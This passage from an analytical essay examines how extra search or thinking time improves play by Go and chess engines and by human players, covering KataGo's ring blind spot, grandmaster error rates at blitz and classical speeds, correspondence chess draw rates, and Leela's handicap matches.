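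KataGo also had a weakness unrelated to rings. One adversary got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no benefit, and the rules against repetition then stopped the network from recapturing. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but did much worse when it used more.

### Why the error can survive more search

Tree search averages the network's evaluations. When the errors are unrelated, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, so a larger search gives a more accurate average. But if the network overrates every position containing a certain kind of ring of stones by 0.4, the average over those positions will be 0.4 too high no matter how many the search visits.

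Only a search that reaches the capture can correct such an error, because the stones then come off the board and the network no longer has to judge whether they are safe. The capture may be many moves away, though, and the search seldom examines the line that leads to it if the policy gives the adversary's key moves a very low probability. Deeper search finds the danger earlier, but possibly still too late to save the ring. Chess engines misjudge fortresses in a similar way.

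Self-play may never expose the mistake. If both sides misjudge a ring as safe, neither attacks it, so few training games show the ring being lost. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely cause because the same weakness appears in programs with different networks. Similarly, Neumann and Gros found that Connect Four networks evaluated common positions best and rare ones worst. Rare positions in Connect Four are usually close to the end of the game and easy to solve by search, but a ring on a full-sized Go board is hard to search as well as rare, so neither the network nor the search handles it well.

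### Chess, Go and shogi compared

Of the curves measured so far, chess has the flattest. Much of the difference from Go comes from draws.

| Program and search | Gain per doubling | Wins per loss | Least share of games lost through a decisive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 9, fastest games | 109 | 5.1 | 30% |
| Stockfish 9, slowest games | 45 | 2.3 | 13% |
| KataGo, 8 to 512 visits | 240 | 4.0 | 60% |
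| KataGo, 512 to 4,096 visits | 208 | 3.3 | 54% |

Chess and Go look much more alike when draws are left out. In the fastest games, the copy of Stockfish with more time won more games per loss than KataGo did, but its rating gain was smaller because 55% of the games were drawn. Draws do not explain all of the flattening in chess, because the ratio of wins to losses also fell in slower games.

The last column applies the bound p ≥ 2E − 1 to the copy with less search. At these levels, KataGo's copy with less search gives up a result it could have kept in at least half its games, compared with a minimum of about one in eight for Stockfish in slow games. KataGo therefore still makes many decisive errors that extra search could remove, which is why it has more to gain.

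The curve can also be flat in a game without draws. In a test cited by Tseng and colleagues, Black won every game when KataGo played itself on 7×7 and 8×8 boards under the usual settings. KataGo's lead developer, David Wu, considers 8×8 Go tentatively solved, though without a rigorous proof. On such a board, two copies would each win their games as Black and finish level, no matter how much longer one of them searched. The curve for full-sized Go must eventually flatten for the same reason, but measurements up to 4,096 visits show little flattening.

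None of these measurements comes from shogi, so we can only infer how it compares. Ponanza's victories over professionals show that it was stronger than they were, but they don't measure how much it gained from each doubling of search time. Shogi's tree is wider than that of chess, and under perfect alpha-beta search a doubling adds about a third of a ply instead of two fifths, which might make it slightly less valuable. But captured pieces return to the board, so a shogi game doesn't run out of attacking material as many drawn chess games do. If strong shogi programs seldom draw, their rating gains should shrink more slowly than those of chess engines, and the curve should look more like Go's. Long matches between copies of a current shogi engine, with one copy given twice the time, would test this directly.

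## How much better do people play when they have more time?

People play much better with minutes for a move than with seconds. In one comparison, strong grandmasters' average error per move was about half as large with three minutes to think as with seven and a half seconds. Each extra minute helps less than the one before, but each doubling of time may help about as much as the previous doubling, at least up to the two or three hours a player gets for a game of classical chess. Even with that much time, the best players make mistakes that a machine can exploit.

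### How people search

A person looks ahead by picking a few candidate moves, imagining the replies and the answers to them, judging the resulting positions and then choosing a move. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* describes these steps and the theory of how experts keep the list of candidates short. According to this theory, experts have stored many typical arrangements of pieces in long-term memory, each linked with moves that often suit it. They draw their candidates from these moves and check them by looking ahead.

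De Groot began this research by asking chess players of different strengths, including masters, to think aloud about the same unfamiliar positions. Stronger players mostly examined better moves, but they did not search noticeably deeper or examine more positions. They also kept returning to the same candidate move, often following it further each time, a habit he called progressive deepening. When the psychologist Fernand Gobet repeated the experiment, masters differed from weak players in more ways than de Groot had found. Some of these differences fitted theories that stress search, and others fitted theories that stress recognition.

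Later work found that experts do look deeper. In 2023 Bas van Opheusden and colleagues studied a version of four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board, which is simple enough to model but too complex for people to play perfectly. They fitted a search program to people's moves and found that it had to look further ahead to match more experienced players. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a closely related model of an expert player. The model runs 636 rounds of search, the average estimated for people after hours of practice, and reaches a depth of about five plies. Nobody observed players going through these rounds, so the estimate depends on the model being roughly right.

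Engines still examine far more positions than people do. When Regan analyses games in full, he normally has the engine search at least 200 million positions before he accepts its evaluation of a move.

Extra time lets a person search only a little deeper. If a player considered exactly two moves at every turn, each further ply would take twice as long as the one before, so going from 7.5 seconds to three minutes would add between four and five plies. Real players gain less because they spend much of the time rechecking the same lines or looking for other moves to consider.

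### The same grandmasters at two speeds

In 1998 and 1999, the chess tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands added a blitz event to its usual classical one. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) examines 104 pairs of games in which the same two players met at both speeds. The 20 players had an average rating of 2671 and included Kasparov, then world champion, in 1999. They had about three minutes a move in classical games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. The chess program Fritz 9 scored nearly every move after the opening by how many pawns worse it was than the program's own choice.

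| Measure | Blitz | Classical |
|---|---|---|
| Moves Fritz could improve on | 27% | 20% |
| Average loss on those moves, in pawns | 1.45 | 0.98 |
| Average loss over all moves | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Average loss, winners only | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Average loss, losers only | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Average loss, White in drawn games | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Average loss, Black in drawn games | 0.25 | 0.08 |

All but two of the 20 players did worse in blitz than in classical games. The classical games allowed 24 times as long per move, or about 4.6 doublings, so if every doubling helped equally, each cut the average loss per move by about 13%. More time made mistakes rarer and smaller. But classical games also varied a lot, and the players who lost them gave away as much per move as the average player did in blitz.

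The averages count every lost pawn equally, including those lost in positions that were already hopeless. In drawn games, which largely avoid this problem, the loss per move was about three times as high in blitz as in slow games. Part of that difference may come from short, quiet draws, which are easy to play accurately and more common in slow games.

A loss measured in pawns doesn't convert neatly into rating points. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, instead used results from matches in which Kasparov played about half a dozen strong opponents at once. His performance fell from a rating of 2750 to 2646, which they considered a small drop for someone with so little time to look ahead. Vidulich and Tsang recount that one group of critics disagreed, pointing out that a drop of 104 points would have moved the world's best player to about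 60th place.

One advantage of simultaneous games as evidence is that only one side is short of time, whereas in blitz both players get worse and the result doesn't show by how much. If Kasparov faced six opponents who each took three minutes a move, he had about 30 seconds for each of his own moves, a loss of 2.6 doublings of thinking time at about 40 rating points per doubling. The 40-point figure is rough, because it comes from one player and depends on an assumption about how the time was divided. Handicap games against engines suggest a much larger effect, since blitz and classical results at rook odds differ by about 600 points.

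Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, found that mostly the same people win at blitz as at slower speeds. Players' blitz rankings accounted for 64 to 81% of the variation in their rankings by ordinary rating. He concluded that differences in skill depend mainly on fast processes such as recognition. But the rankings don't measure how much worse people play at blitz, which matters more for a comparison with machines. They would stay the same even if every player became 300 points weaker at blitz.

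### Inferring a rating from the moves

Regan's method can, in principle, measure that drop in rating points without results against a common opponent. He explains it in his University at Buffalo course notes, *Model Structure and Principles*. The engine first scores every legal move in a position. The model then calculates how far each move falls short of the best one, and scales the shortfall so that losing half a pawn counts for less when one side is already winning easily.

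Next, the model turns the shortfalls into probabilities. If the best move has probability p₁, another move that is worse by d has probability

p = p₁^L, where L = e^((d/s)^c).

The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, which determines p₁. A player with a low value of s notices small differences between moves. The other parameter, c, controls how quickly a move's probability falls as its shortfall grows.

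Suppose a position has three legal moves: the best one, one that is 0.1 pawns worse and one that is 0.4 pawns worse. With s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the model gives them probabilities of 65%, 31% and 4%. With s = 0.4 and the same c, the probabilities are 51%, 33% and 16%. The player with s = 0.4 loses about twice as much per move on average as the player with s = 0.1, which is roughly the difference between blitz and classical games at Wijk aan Zee.

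To rate a player, Regan chooses the values of s and c that best fit the moves in that player's games. He has already fitted the model to large sets of games by people with known ratings, so he can look up which rating usually goes with those values. This method takes into account how good the alternative moves were, whereas a simple average of lost pawns would overrate someone who had mostly easy positions.

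The first version of the model assumed that players judge moves by their true value, with some error. Regan later found that how good a move looks at first also matters. When the engine Rybka scored two moves as exactly equal, people chose the one it listed first 58% of the time, apparently because that move had scored higher earlier in the search. He therefore uses the scores from shallower searches to predict what people will play, and only the deepest scores to judge how well they played. He says weaker players are more likely to be distracted by moves that look good at first.

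The notes don't break ratings down by time control. Measuring the effect of time would require fitting the model separately to blitz, rapid and classical games by the same people and comparing the ratings.

### Why long thinks often end in worse moves

In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) studied more than 215,000 moves by chess players rated 2500 or higher. They found that the longer players thought about a move, the less likely they were to play Stockfish's first choice. In classical games, that chance was about 2.3 percentage points lower for each extra minute spent on the move. The pattern was similar in rapid and blitz once they allowed for the shorter thinking times.

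Players reply at once when the right move is obvious and stop to think when it isn't, so long thinks are concentrated in hard positions. The fall therefore doesn't mean that thinking makes moves worse. Sunde and colleagues tried to adjust for difficulty by measuring how many positions Stockfish had to search and how clearly its first choice beat the second, but the fall shrank only to 1.8 points. They suggest that some positions are hard for people in ways that an engine's workload doesn't capture.

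World championship games show the benefit of time more directly. Vidulich and Tsang studied 11 title matches played under a limit of 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. The champions spent more than six minutes a move on moves 11 to 20, but less than two minutes a move on the last five before the limit. Their average loss rose steadily from move 21 to move 40, then dropped sharply over the next five moves, after both players had received another hour. Games at the time were normally adjourned after about five hours, so overnight analysis probably explains some of that improvement.

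Moves that took less than a minute usually lost less than slower ones, because the champions could tell when a position needed little thought. These quick moves were much worse when a player had five minutes or less left before the time limit. Only a small share of quick moves were mistakes, but those mistakes lost more than a pawn on average.

### What more time does not repair

More time helps only if the player uses it to consider the right move. In an experiment by Jerad Moxley and colleagues, summarised by Vidulich and Tsang, players had five minutes to find the best move in a position while speaking their thoughts aloud. The stronger group, with an average rating of 2194, kept the first move they mentioned in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of difficult ones. In both groups, the players' final choices after a few minutes of thought were better than their first ideas, but the experiment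 doesn't show how much another hour would have helped.

Players may overlook some moves however long they think. Sunde and colleagues compared Stockfish's choices with those of Maia, a neural network trained to predict human moves without searching. Grandmasters played better in positions where Maia's choice was close to Stockfish's. When the best move looks unnatural to people, they miss it more often. In LMU's *Complex decisions* (2026), Sunde says that people who don't grasp a situation quickly find it hard to work it out rationally afterwards. An engine with enough time will eventually try even an unnatural-looking move.

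Memory sets another limit. A player who calculates eight plies ahead has to picture the board after each side has made four moves, while the real pieces stay where they are. The player can easily forget that a piece has moved or that a pawn no longer guards a square. More time lets them check a line again, but doesn't let them keep many more lines in mind at once. In van Opheusden's study, experts planned deeper and also remembered positions more accurately, so practice probably raises this limit more than an extra hour does.

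Sunde and colleagues found that players with more time left on the clock chose better moves, even at the same stage of the game, so tiredness is unlikely to explain the result. But their estimate also leaves out the added fatigue of a longer game. A player with twice as much time has to concentrate for up to twice as long, which could cancel some of the benefit.

The difficulty of the position may matter more than thinking time. Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan found that the share of legal moves that were blunders could predict mistakes better than the player's skill or the time available (reported in Collins, *Why Do People Make Mistakes in Chess (or Medicine or Driving)?*). A machine that steers towards difficult positions can therefore undo part of what a person gains by thinking longer.

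Classical games still contain plenty of errors. Ismail (2023), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, measured them in points instead of pawns. For each move, he subtracted the expected score after the move played from the expected score after the engine's best move, estimating both from Stockfish's results against itself, and added up the losses over the game. In world championship games, Magnus Carlsen lost 0.41 points a game on average, Anand 0.40 and Kasparov 0.52. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official champion, lost 1.3.

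Each side starts a level game with an expected score of half a point. If Carlsen made the same errors against an opponent who made none, he would score at least 0.09 points a game on average, or no more than about 400 rating points behind. He would face harder problems against a strong engine than against his human challengers, so the real gap could be larger. It could also be smaller, because some of the errors Ismail counted may have been harmless differences between drawing moves. Carlsen's average loss across all his elite classical games was 0.66 points, so the opponent and the preparation seem to matter a good deal even when the time control is about the same.

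### Long games in shogi and Go

Shogi's most important matches allow more time than classical chess. Gakusei Shinbun's *The 82nd Meijin title match, Game 1* (2024) gives the limit as nine hours per player over two days. In a game of 60 moves a side, that is nine minutes a move, three times as long as in the Wijk aan Zee classical games. Leading players can still spoil good positions in such games. The newspaper calls Sota Fujii's win over Masayuki Toyoshima in this game a great comeback, which means Toyoshima had the better position at some point and lost it.

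One comeback can't show how often that happens. Fujita and Takeuchi (2024), in *Differences of Feature or Mean value loss between AI and Humans*, compared people and shogi programs by their average loss per move and by how often they played certain kinds of move. They found differences on several measures and noted that few researchers had studied these in detail. Comparing the same professionals' errors in fast televised games and two-day title games would be a useful next step. Researchers could use KataGo to make the same comparison for Go professionals, although it would miss errors in positions that its network misjudges.

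Fujii also played the move that people most often cite as proof of how deeply a person can read. In a title match against Akira Watanabe in June 2020, he defended with a quiet silver move that a shogi engine reportedly ranked first only after searching hundreds of millions of positions. That report is unconfirmed and, even if accurate, covers only one program's analysis of one position.

Fujii can't have found the move by searching 300 million positions, which would take him nearly five years at Schaeffer's estimate of two positions a second for a person. Sunde and colleagues estimate that modern chess engines search 10 to 100 million positions a second on an ordinary computer, so a shogi engine of similar speed would need only 3 to 30 seconds. The search count mainly measures how long that engine took to switch to the move. Another engine, or the same one with different settings, might have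 switched to it much sooner.

An engine's first choice may also be barely better than its second. Regan finds that chess engines score two or more moves as equal best in 8 to 10% of positions. Fujii has played thousands of moves in professional games, and people remember this one because it was striking. The move suggests that a great player's judgement can sometimes find what a brief search misses. Measuring how often this happens would require taking every position in which an engine's first choice changed late in its search, and counting how often the player had chosen the engine's final move.

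### From seconds to hours

Sunde and colleagues' data also allow a rough check on whether the benefit of time shrinks. They estimated how much the chance of playing Stockfish's first choice rose with each extra minute left on the clock, among moves that took equally long. The last column below applies their estimates to a player who has half the usual starting time left and receives 10% more.

| Format | Half the usual time | Gain per extra minute, in percentage points | Gain from 10% more time, in percentage points |
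|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz | 1½ minutes | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| Rapid | 7½ minutes | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Classical | 60 minutes | 0.08 | 0.48 |

An extra minute helps nearly 30 times as much in blitz as in classical chess, but 10% more time helps about equally in all three time controls. This is consistent with each doubling of time adding a roughly constant amount, here two to four percentage points. The blitz figure is the least certain, because it fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant in a more detailed version of the analysis. The comparisons are also within games, where players decide how to spend their time, so they don't prove that a slower time control would have the same effect.

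At Wijk aan Zee, the share of moves that Fritz could not improve on rose from 73% to 80% over 4.6 doublings of thinking time, or about 1.5 percentage points per doubling. The two studies' estimates agree reasonably well, given that they used different engines and players. Human play therefore probably improves with the logarithm of thinking time, quickly over the first seconds and slowly over the later minutes, with no clear sign of levelling off by three minutes a move. The number of rating points each doubling adds is much less certain, and we can infer little from these measurements about how well people play when they have days for a move.

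## What happens when each move may take days?

Correspondence chess, in which players send each other their moves and may spend days on each one, comes closer to unlimited time than any other serious form of the game. Until the late 1990s, players analysed their games largely without engines, and they still lost often. Players now rely on engines, which the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits, and almost every game between the best of them ends in a draw. We can learn from those draws about engines and about how hard it is to win from the normal starting position, but very little about how well people play unaided.

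### How much thinking a few days allow

The ICCF's standard limit is ten moves in 50 days, or five days a move. That is 2,400 times the three minutes a move that grandmasters had at Wijk aan Zee, or about 11 doublings. But players think for far less time than that. A player in a world championship final usually has 16 games in progress. If they spend four hours a day on chess, they have about 75 minutes for each move, only 4.6 doublings more than three minutes.

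The step from blitz to classical chess at Wijk aan Zee was also 4.6 doublings, and it roughly halved the average error. If the next step of that size did the same, the error would fall from 0.20 pawns a move to about 0.10. It might fall further, because correspondence players can move the pieces on a board, write down their analysis and look things up in books, so they are less limited by memory.

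More time does not prevent every human mistake. A contributor to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a forum thread begun by Uski (2023), recounts a postal game between Karl and Francis Brenzinger that lasted from 1859 to 1875. Black took seven months over his 45th move. White then made a mistake that chess magazines blamed on impatience, and resigned five moves later.

### Before strong engines

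Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd world correspondence championship, began playing before engines mattered. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) recalls that as late as 1996 commercial engines were too weak to influence play much.

The results from that time are far from those of perfect players. According to figures from CCLA, the Correspondence Chess League of America, only 37% of games in the first ten world championship finals, played between 1950 and 1984, were draws. If chess is a draw with perfect play, somebody made a decisive error in nearly all the others. (A few players may have lost by running out of time or withdrawing.)

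The average finalist lost 31% of his games, so p, the chance that he made a decisive error in a game, was at least 31%. A perfect player would therefore have been rated at least 110 points above him. The true gap was probably a good deal larger, because opponents who made this many mistakes themselves must also have missed some of his.

Hans Berliner's victory in the fifth final, which ran from 1965 to 1968, is even harder to reconcile with near-perfect play. He scored 14 points in 16 games, with twelve more wins than losses, and finished three points ahead of the field. That score corresponds to a lead of about 340 rating points over his opponents. Sixteen games are a small sample, and the winner of a tournament has usually had some luck. But at least twelve of his opponents lost to another person despite having days for each move, so they cannot have been close to perfect.

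Edwards recently used neural-network engines to check his old correspondence games and found serious errors in almost all of them. He was a strong player at the time, and won an invitational tournament in 1996 with a score of +9. But he does not say how many errors he found, what he counts as serious or how many errors changed the result. An engine's evaluation may drop sharply when a player goes from an easily won position to one that is still winning but harder to win, and that isn't a decisive error.

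No larger engine study of correspondence chess from this period seems to exist. One would be fairly easy to do, because the moves of nearly all the games from the finals can be downloaded. The most useful result would be the share of games in which each player turned a position they could have held into a losing one, whether or not the opponent took advantage.

Such a study could also help to compare days per move with hours per game, since draw rates alone cannot. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that fewer than 25% of the classical games in Magnus Carlsen's five world championship matches were decisive, compared with 63% of games in the first ten correspondence finals. This doesn't mean that people play better with less time, because Carlsen and his challengers were close in strength and had prepared with engines, while a correspondence final brought together more than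 a dozen players of varying strength.

The claim that strong, unhurried players approach perfect play therefore fails for the players in these finals, but it could still hold for someone stronger. Although two early champions, Viacheslav Ragozin and Albéric O'Kelly, were also grandmasters at ordinary chess, a player of Carlsen's strength with days for every move might make far fewer mistakes than they did. This would be difficult to test now, because nobody can check whether a player at home is using an engine.

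### Crowds against champions

In a few exhibition games, a champion has played against a crowd that chose its moves by vote, with about a day allowed for each move. The champion has usually won.

| Champion | Crowd | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov, 1999 | More than 50,000 | Kasparov won in 62 moves |
| Anand, 2024 | About 70,000 | Anand won |
| Carlsen, 2025 | More than 143,000 | Draw in 32 moves |

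Kasparov's game lasted four months, and he wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other. Voters were free to run chess programs at home, so the crowd was not limited to human analysis. The figures for Anand's game come from Deccan Herald (2025).

Carlsen's game began with the pieces shuffled, so neither side could rely on opening theory. Rediff's *Carlsen held to a draw by more than 1.4 lakh players* (2025) reports that each side had 24 hours per move. The host, Chess.com, bans engines in its own daily games, but it would have struggled to enforce a ban on so many voters.

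The crowd was also less independent than its size suggests. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that five coaches, all titled players, gave it analysis. It cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, an average of only about 16,000 a move. On move five, 35% of voters chose a move that would have lost a piece, and that move fell only 700 votes short of winning. Carlsen thought he was slightly better early on but then played imprecisely, and said the crowd "didn't give me a single chance" after that.

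Even with a day for each move, thousands of people chose an elementary blunder, though voting and coaching prevented it from being played. The draw is weak evidence that a well-organised group can avoid losing to a champion, but we can infer little from it about how either side would do against an engine. The 1999 game is just as hard to interpret, because both the crowd and Kasparov could have used computers.

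### How the wins disappeared

The championship results changed soon after engines became useful. Draw rates in the table are calculated from the numbers of games. The last row comes from Tani (2025), *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, and all the other rows come from CCLA.

| Final | Years | Games | Draws | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 132 | 49 | 37% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 120 | 52 | 43% |
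| 15th | 1996–2002 | 120 | 43 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 105 | 71 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 120 | 90 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 136 | 127 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 136 | 121 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 136 | 126 | 93% |

The 16th final, which started in 1999, was the first in which more than half the games were drawn. Home computers began to give players useful help at about that time. Opening databases were also improving, so engines may not explain all of the early rise in draws.

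White also took a growing share of the remaining wins. In the first ten finals, White won 1.5 games for each Black win. From the 26th final to the 30th, White won 64 games and Black 18, or 3.6 to 1. The small advantage of moving first seems to have mattered more as there were fewer large mistakes to decide games.

The slight rise in decisive games in the 32nd final seems to come from one player, who lost 13 of his 16 games. The Spectator reports that he seems to have forfeited nearly all of those 13, since they ended abruptly in satisfactory positions. If his other three games were draws, the remaining players drew 116 of their 120 games with one another, or 97%.

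Edwards won that title with two wins and 14 draws. One win came against the player who forfeited, and the other came after an opponent blundered, almost certainly by entering the wrong move. The Spectator found only one ordinary decisive game among the other 120, a win by Sergey Osipov after a long attack. CCLA's totals imply there were more, but by either count the players hardly ever won by playing better chess.

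Every game in the 33rd final was drawn except ten that were unfinished when Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died during the event. His opponents in those games were awarded wins, which gave each of them half a point more than a draw would have. That half point decided the title. The ten had drawn all their other games, so they tied for first, and Tani records all of them as world champion.

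The 34th final began in December 2024 with 15 players instead of the usual 17, because the organisers could not find enough qualified people who wanted to play. According to Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, its players had finished 54% of their games by August 2026, and all were draws. The next final is due to start in 2027. Entries for the preliminary stage rose by 23% in 2026, which suggests that interest has held up at the lower levels.

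### What the human still added

For some years a person with an engine could beat an engine alone. Kasparov introduced the idea of pairing the two, which he called advanced chess, in a 1998 match against Topalov. Each player had a computer beside him, and they drew 3–3. From 2004, freestyle tournaments let teams use any combination of people and programs.

Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first of a series of large freestyle tournaments in 2005, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Their skill with the software evidently made up for their weaker chess. In 2017 an engine, Zor, won a major freestyle tournament, and the best human-machine team came third. One tournament can't show that people had become useless, and Kasparov maintained that year that a team with the right operator could still beat the strongest computer.

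In correspondence chess, people could still help by taking the engine to positions it misjudged. Edwards gives an example from his game against Carlos Cruzado Dueñas. A book on the opening recommended castling on move 21, and engines of the time agreed, because White would be a pawn up in the endgame that followed. But Black could block the position on the dark squares and draw. Edwards instead moved a rook and reached a different endgame, which he judged winning. He won on move 77, far beyond what the engines could calculate from move 21.

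Edwards also prepared a new bishop move for a game against Evgeny Lobanov, the Russian correspondence champion, in a tournament that started in 2017. A shallow search indicated that Black could win a piece in reply. The refutation, a bishop sacrifice by White, does not appear until nine plies into the line. Edwards describes the move as "human inspired and computer confirmed". He groups it with examples of play beyond the computers' horizon, but since a computer could confirm the idea, his contribution was to choose the line for the engine to search.

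By the 32nd final, finding such a position was no longer enough. In his game against Osipov, Edwards made a long-term plan in a position where the pawns had become fixed, much as Kramnik had done against Fritz. He wanted to induce Black to advance a pawn three times, and then to bring his own pieces round for an attack. He didn't get the first advance until move 71. He believed he could force the second, but not before Black could claim a draw under the 50-move rule, so he tried something else. The game was drawn after 119 moves.

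Edwards thinks this kind of manoeuvring may be the main hope left to people, but he spent thousands of hours trying to win one game in the final and failed. Nothing in the 33rd final suggested that human ingenuity or better hardware still produced wins. Uski suggested on the forum that Tansel Turgut was using a machine with 256 processor threads. If so, Turgut still shared the title with nine other players.

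### Why almost every game is a draw

The simplest explanation is that a strong engine with days to search almost never makes a decisive error from the normal starting position. The 126 draws in the 33rd final support this, but the true rate of decisive games could still be as high as about 2.4%. At that rate, each player would lose about one game in 80.

But losses reveal only the errors that an opponent exploits. Uski wrote that the draws were no wonder with "17 SF [Stockfish] versions playing". Another contributor, Uri Blass, doubted that the players simply copied Stockfish's moves, but believed that they all used it to check their own choices. If so, both players may miss a mistake that Stockfish misses, and the game may still end in a draw.

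Edwards's win against Cruzado Dueñas shows how a draw could hide a missed win. If Edwards had followed the engines and castled, the game would probably have been drawn. Nobody could have told from the result that Black had reached a lost position and White had missed the win.

Shared blind spots are unlikely to explain all the draws, because top engines of different designs also draw nearly all their games from balanced openings at slow speeds. But different designs can still make the same mistake, as Stockfish and Leela did in the fortress described earlier. Researchers could test this directly by analysing the drawn finals again with stronger engines from several years later and counting how often a player missed a win.

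Chess also has a wide drawing margin, meaning one side can be clearly better and still be unable to win against good defence. A reader commenting on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* gives the example of rook against knight, where the side with the rook has more material but correspondence players would agree a draw.

A simple model shows why the margin needed to win matters. Suppose a game stays drawn until one side is a full pawn ahead, and each player loses a tenth of a pawn on one move in five, at random. Over 40 moves, one side gets a lead big enough to win in only about 1% of games. That rises to about a third of games if each slip loses a fifth of a pawn instead, or if slips stay at a tenth of a pawn but a half-pawn lead is enough to win.

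| Cost of each slip | Lead needed to win | Decisive games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 pawns | 1 pawn | About 1% |
| 0.2 pawns | 1 pawn | About a third |
| 0.1 pawns | Half a pawn | About a third |

Real evaluations don't add up this neatly, but the model shows that a high draw rate could come from very accurate play or from a forgiving game. Both can be true. A player only has to keep the draw to play perfectly, and the wider the margin, the more moves do that. Engines may be nearly perfect from the normal starting position but make many decisive errors from harder ones.

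None of this brings unaided people any closer to perfect play. A finalist who has drawn all his games with Stockfish's help might lose nearly every game against it on his own. The finals show only that, against an opponent with a strong engine and days to use it, even a much deeper search would win few extra games from the standard starting position, unless it found mistakes that today's engines miss.

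The ICCF is now testing games in which players must start from less balanced positions. *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration* (Bokar, 2025) announces an unrated trial with openings supplied by TCEC, the engine championship that uses unbalanced openings to avoid draws. If the trial goes well, the federation may extend the format and eventually let players earn titles in it, while keeping ordinary correspondence chess for those who prefer it.

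ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* describes two sections of seven players, all rated 2500 or higher. Section B has 42 games, so each pair of players meets twice. In *ICCF tries to value draws*, a thread begun by Uski (2025), Harvey Williamson, a participant, looked forward to a tournament that would not consist almost entirely of draws.

Some of the openings may already be won for one side, so more wins would not necessarily mean more mistakes. The pairs of games are more informative if the players take each side of the same opening in turn, as in TCEC. If one player then scores more than the other, at least one of them has made a decisive error despite having an engine and five days a move. The trial began on 1 September 2025, and a 60-move game in which both players used all their time would last until April 2027, even if neither took any of the 45 days of leave allowed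 to each player every year.

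## How large a handicap can machines give to strong players?

In classical chess, Leela can give about a knight to a strong grandmaster, or a rook to an international master (the title below grandmaster), and expect an even score. In blitz it can give the same players considerably more. These estimates come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, by Larry Kaufman, the Komodo developer, who runs Leela's handicap bots. The classical estimates rest on very few games. In Go, the best professionals probably need a handicap of around two stones, but there is even less evidence for that.

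### What a handicap measures

Very strong programs win nearly every level game against people, so these games no longer show which program is stronger. A handicap makes the result uncertain again.

This tests people differently from a level game. A program that starts a knight down is almost certainly in a lost position before it moves, so it can't even draw unless its opponent makes a mistake. Let q be the probability that the person gives up the win at some point, and r the probability that the person goes on to lose. The machine's expected score is then

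E = r + (q − r)/2 = (q + r)/2.

For an even score, q and r must add up to 1. For example, the person might let the win slip in 70% of games and lose 30%.

Perfect play, as defined earlier, doesn't help the side giving odds. Every move from a lost position leaves it lost, so a perfect player has no reason to prefer one move over another. To have any chance, the machine must choose moves that its opponent is likely to answer wrongly. The largest handicap it can give therefore depends on both how deeply it searches and how well it predicts human mistakes.

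Handicaps don't convert to rating points at a fixed rate either. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) values a knight at 3 points, a rook at 4.6 and a queen at 9, and equates one point with roughly 70 rating points. But it also reports a gap of more than 400 rating points between queen odds and "queen for knight", in which Leela gives up its queen and the opponent gives up a knight. Those handicaps differ by only 3 points of material, so each point is worth over 130 rating points. A piece also matters more between stronger players. A missing knight may make little difference between two beginners, but it would decide every game between perfect players, and no rating lead could make up for it.

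### Before Leela

The engine Rybka could give grandmasters a pawn, but not much more. In 2007 it beat Jaan Ehlvest in a match despite starting each game a pawn down. In 2008 it drew 4–4 with Roman Dzindzichashvili after giving him a pawn and the first move. It lost 4–0 when it gave a knight to John Meyer, a FIDE master (one rank below international master).

Komodo gave smaller handicaps to better players. It beat Hikaru Nakamura 2½–1½ in 2016 and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave 4½–1½ in 2018, with a different handicap in each game. At knight odds, it lost 5–1 to the grandmaster David Smerdon in 2020. Komodo's successor, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters, according to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024).

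### Leela's matches

Since November 2023, volunteers from the Leela project have run bots on Lichess that give odds to anyone who challenges them. By December 2025 the bots had played more than a million games, and had started most of them without a queen. The table lists their main contests with strong players and gives the human's points first. A time control of 3+2 means three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move.

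| Opponent | Leela gave | Time control | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | 5+3, 3+2 and 3+1 | 7–3 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman, autumn 2024 | Knight | 15+10 | 3–15 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Ten games at 3+2, four slower | 4½–9½ |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | 60+30 | 4½–3½ |
| Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | ½–8½ |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Knight | 3+2 | 2–14 |
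| Hikaru Nakamura, June 2025 | Rook | 3+2 | 4½–9½ |
| 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | Rook | 90+30 | 9–22 |
| Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | Queen for knight | 3+1 | 20–14 |

Sadler (2024) reports in *GM David Navara* that Navara prepared by playing through more than 250 of the bot's games by hand and setting himself five rules, including exchanging queens when possible and keeping the position quiet. After winning the first two games easily, he chose to shorten the time control to give Leela better chances. He was short of time in both games he lost.

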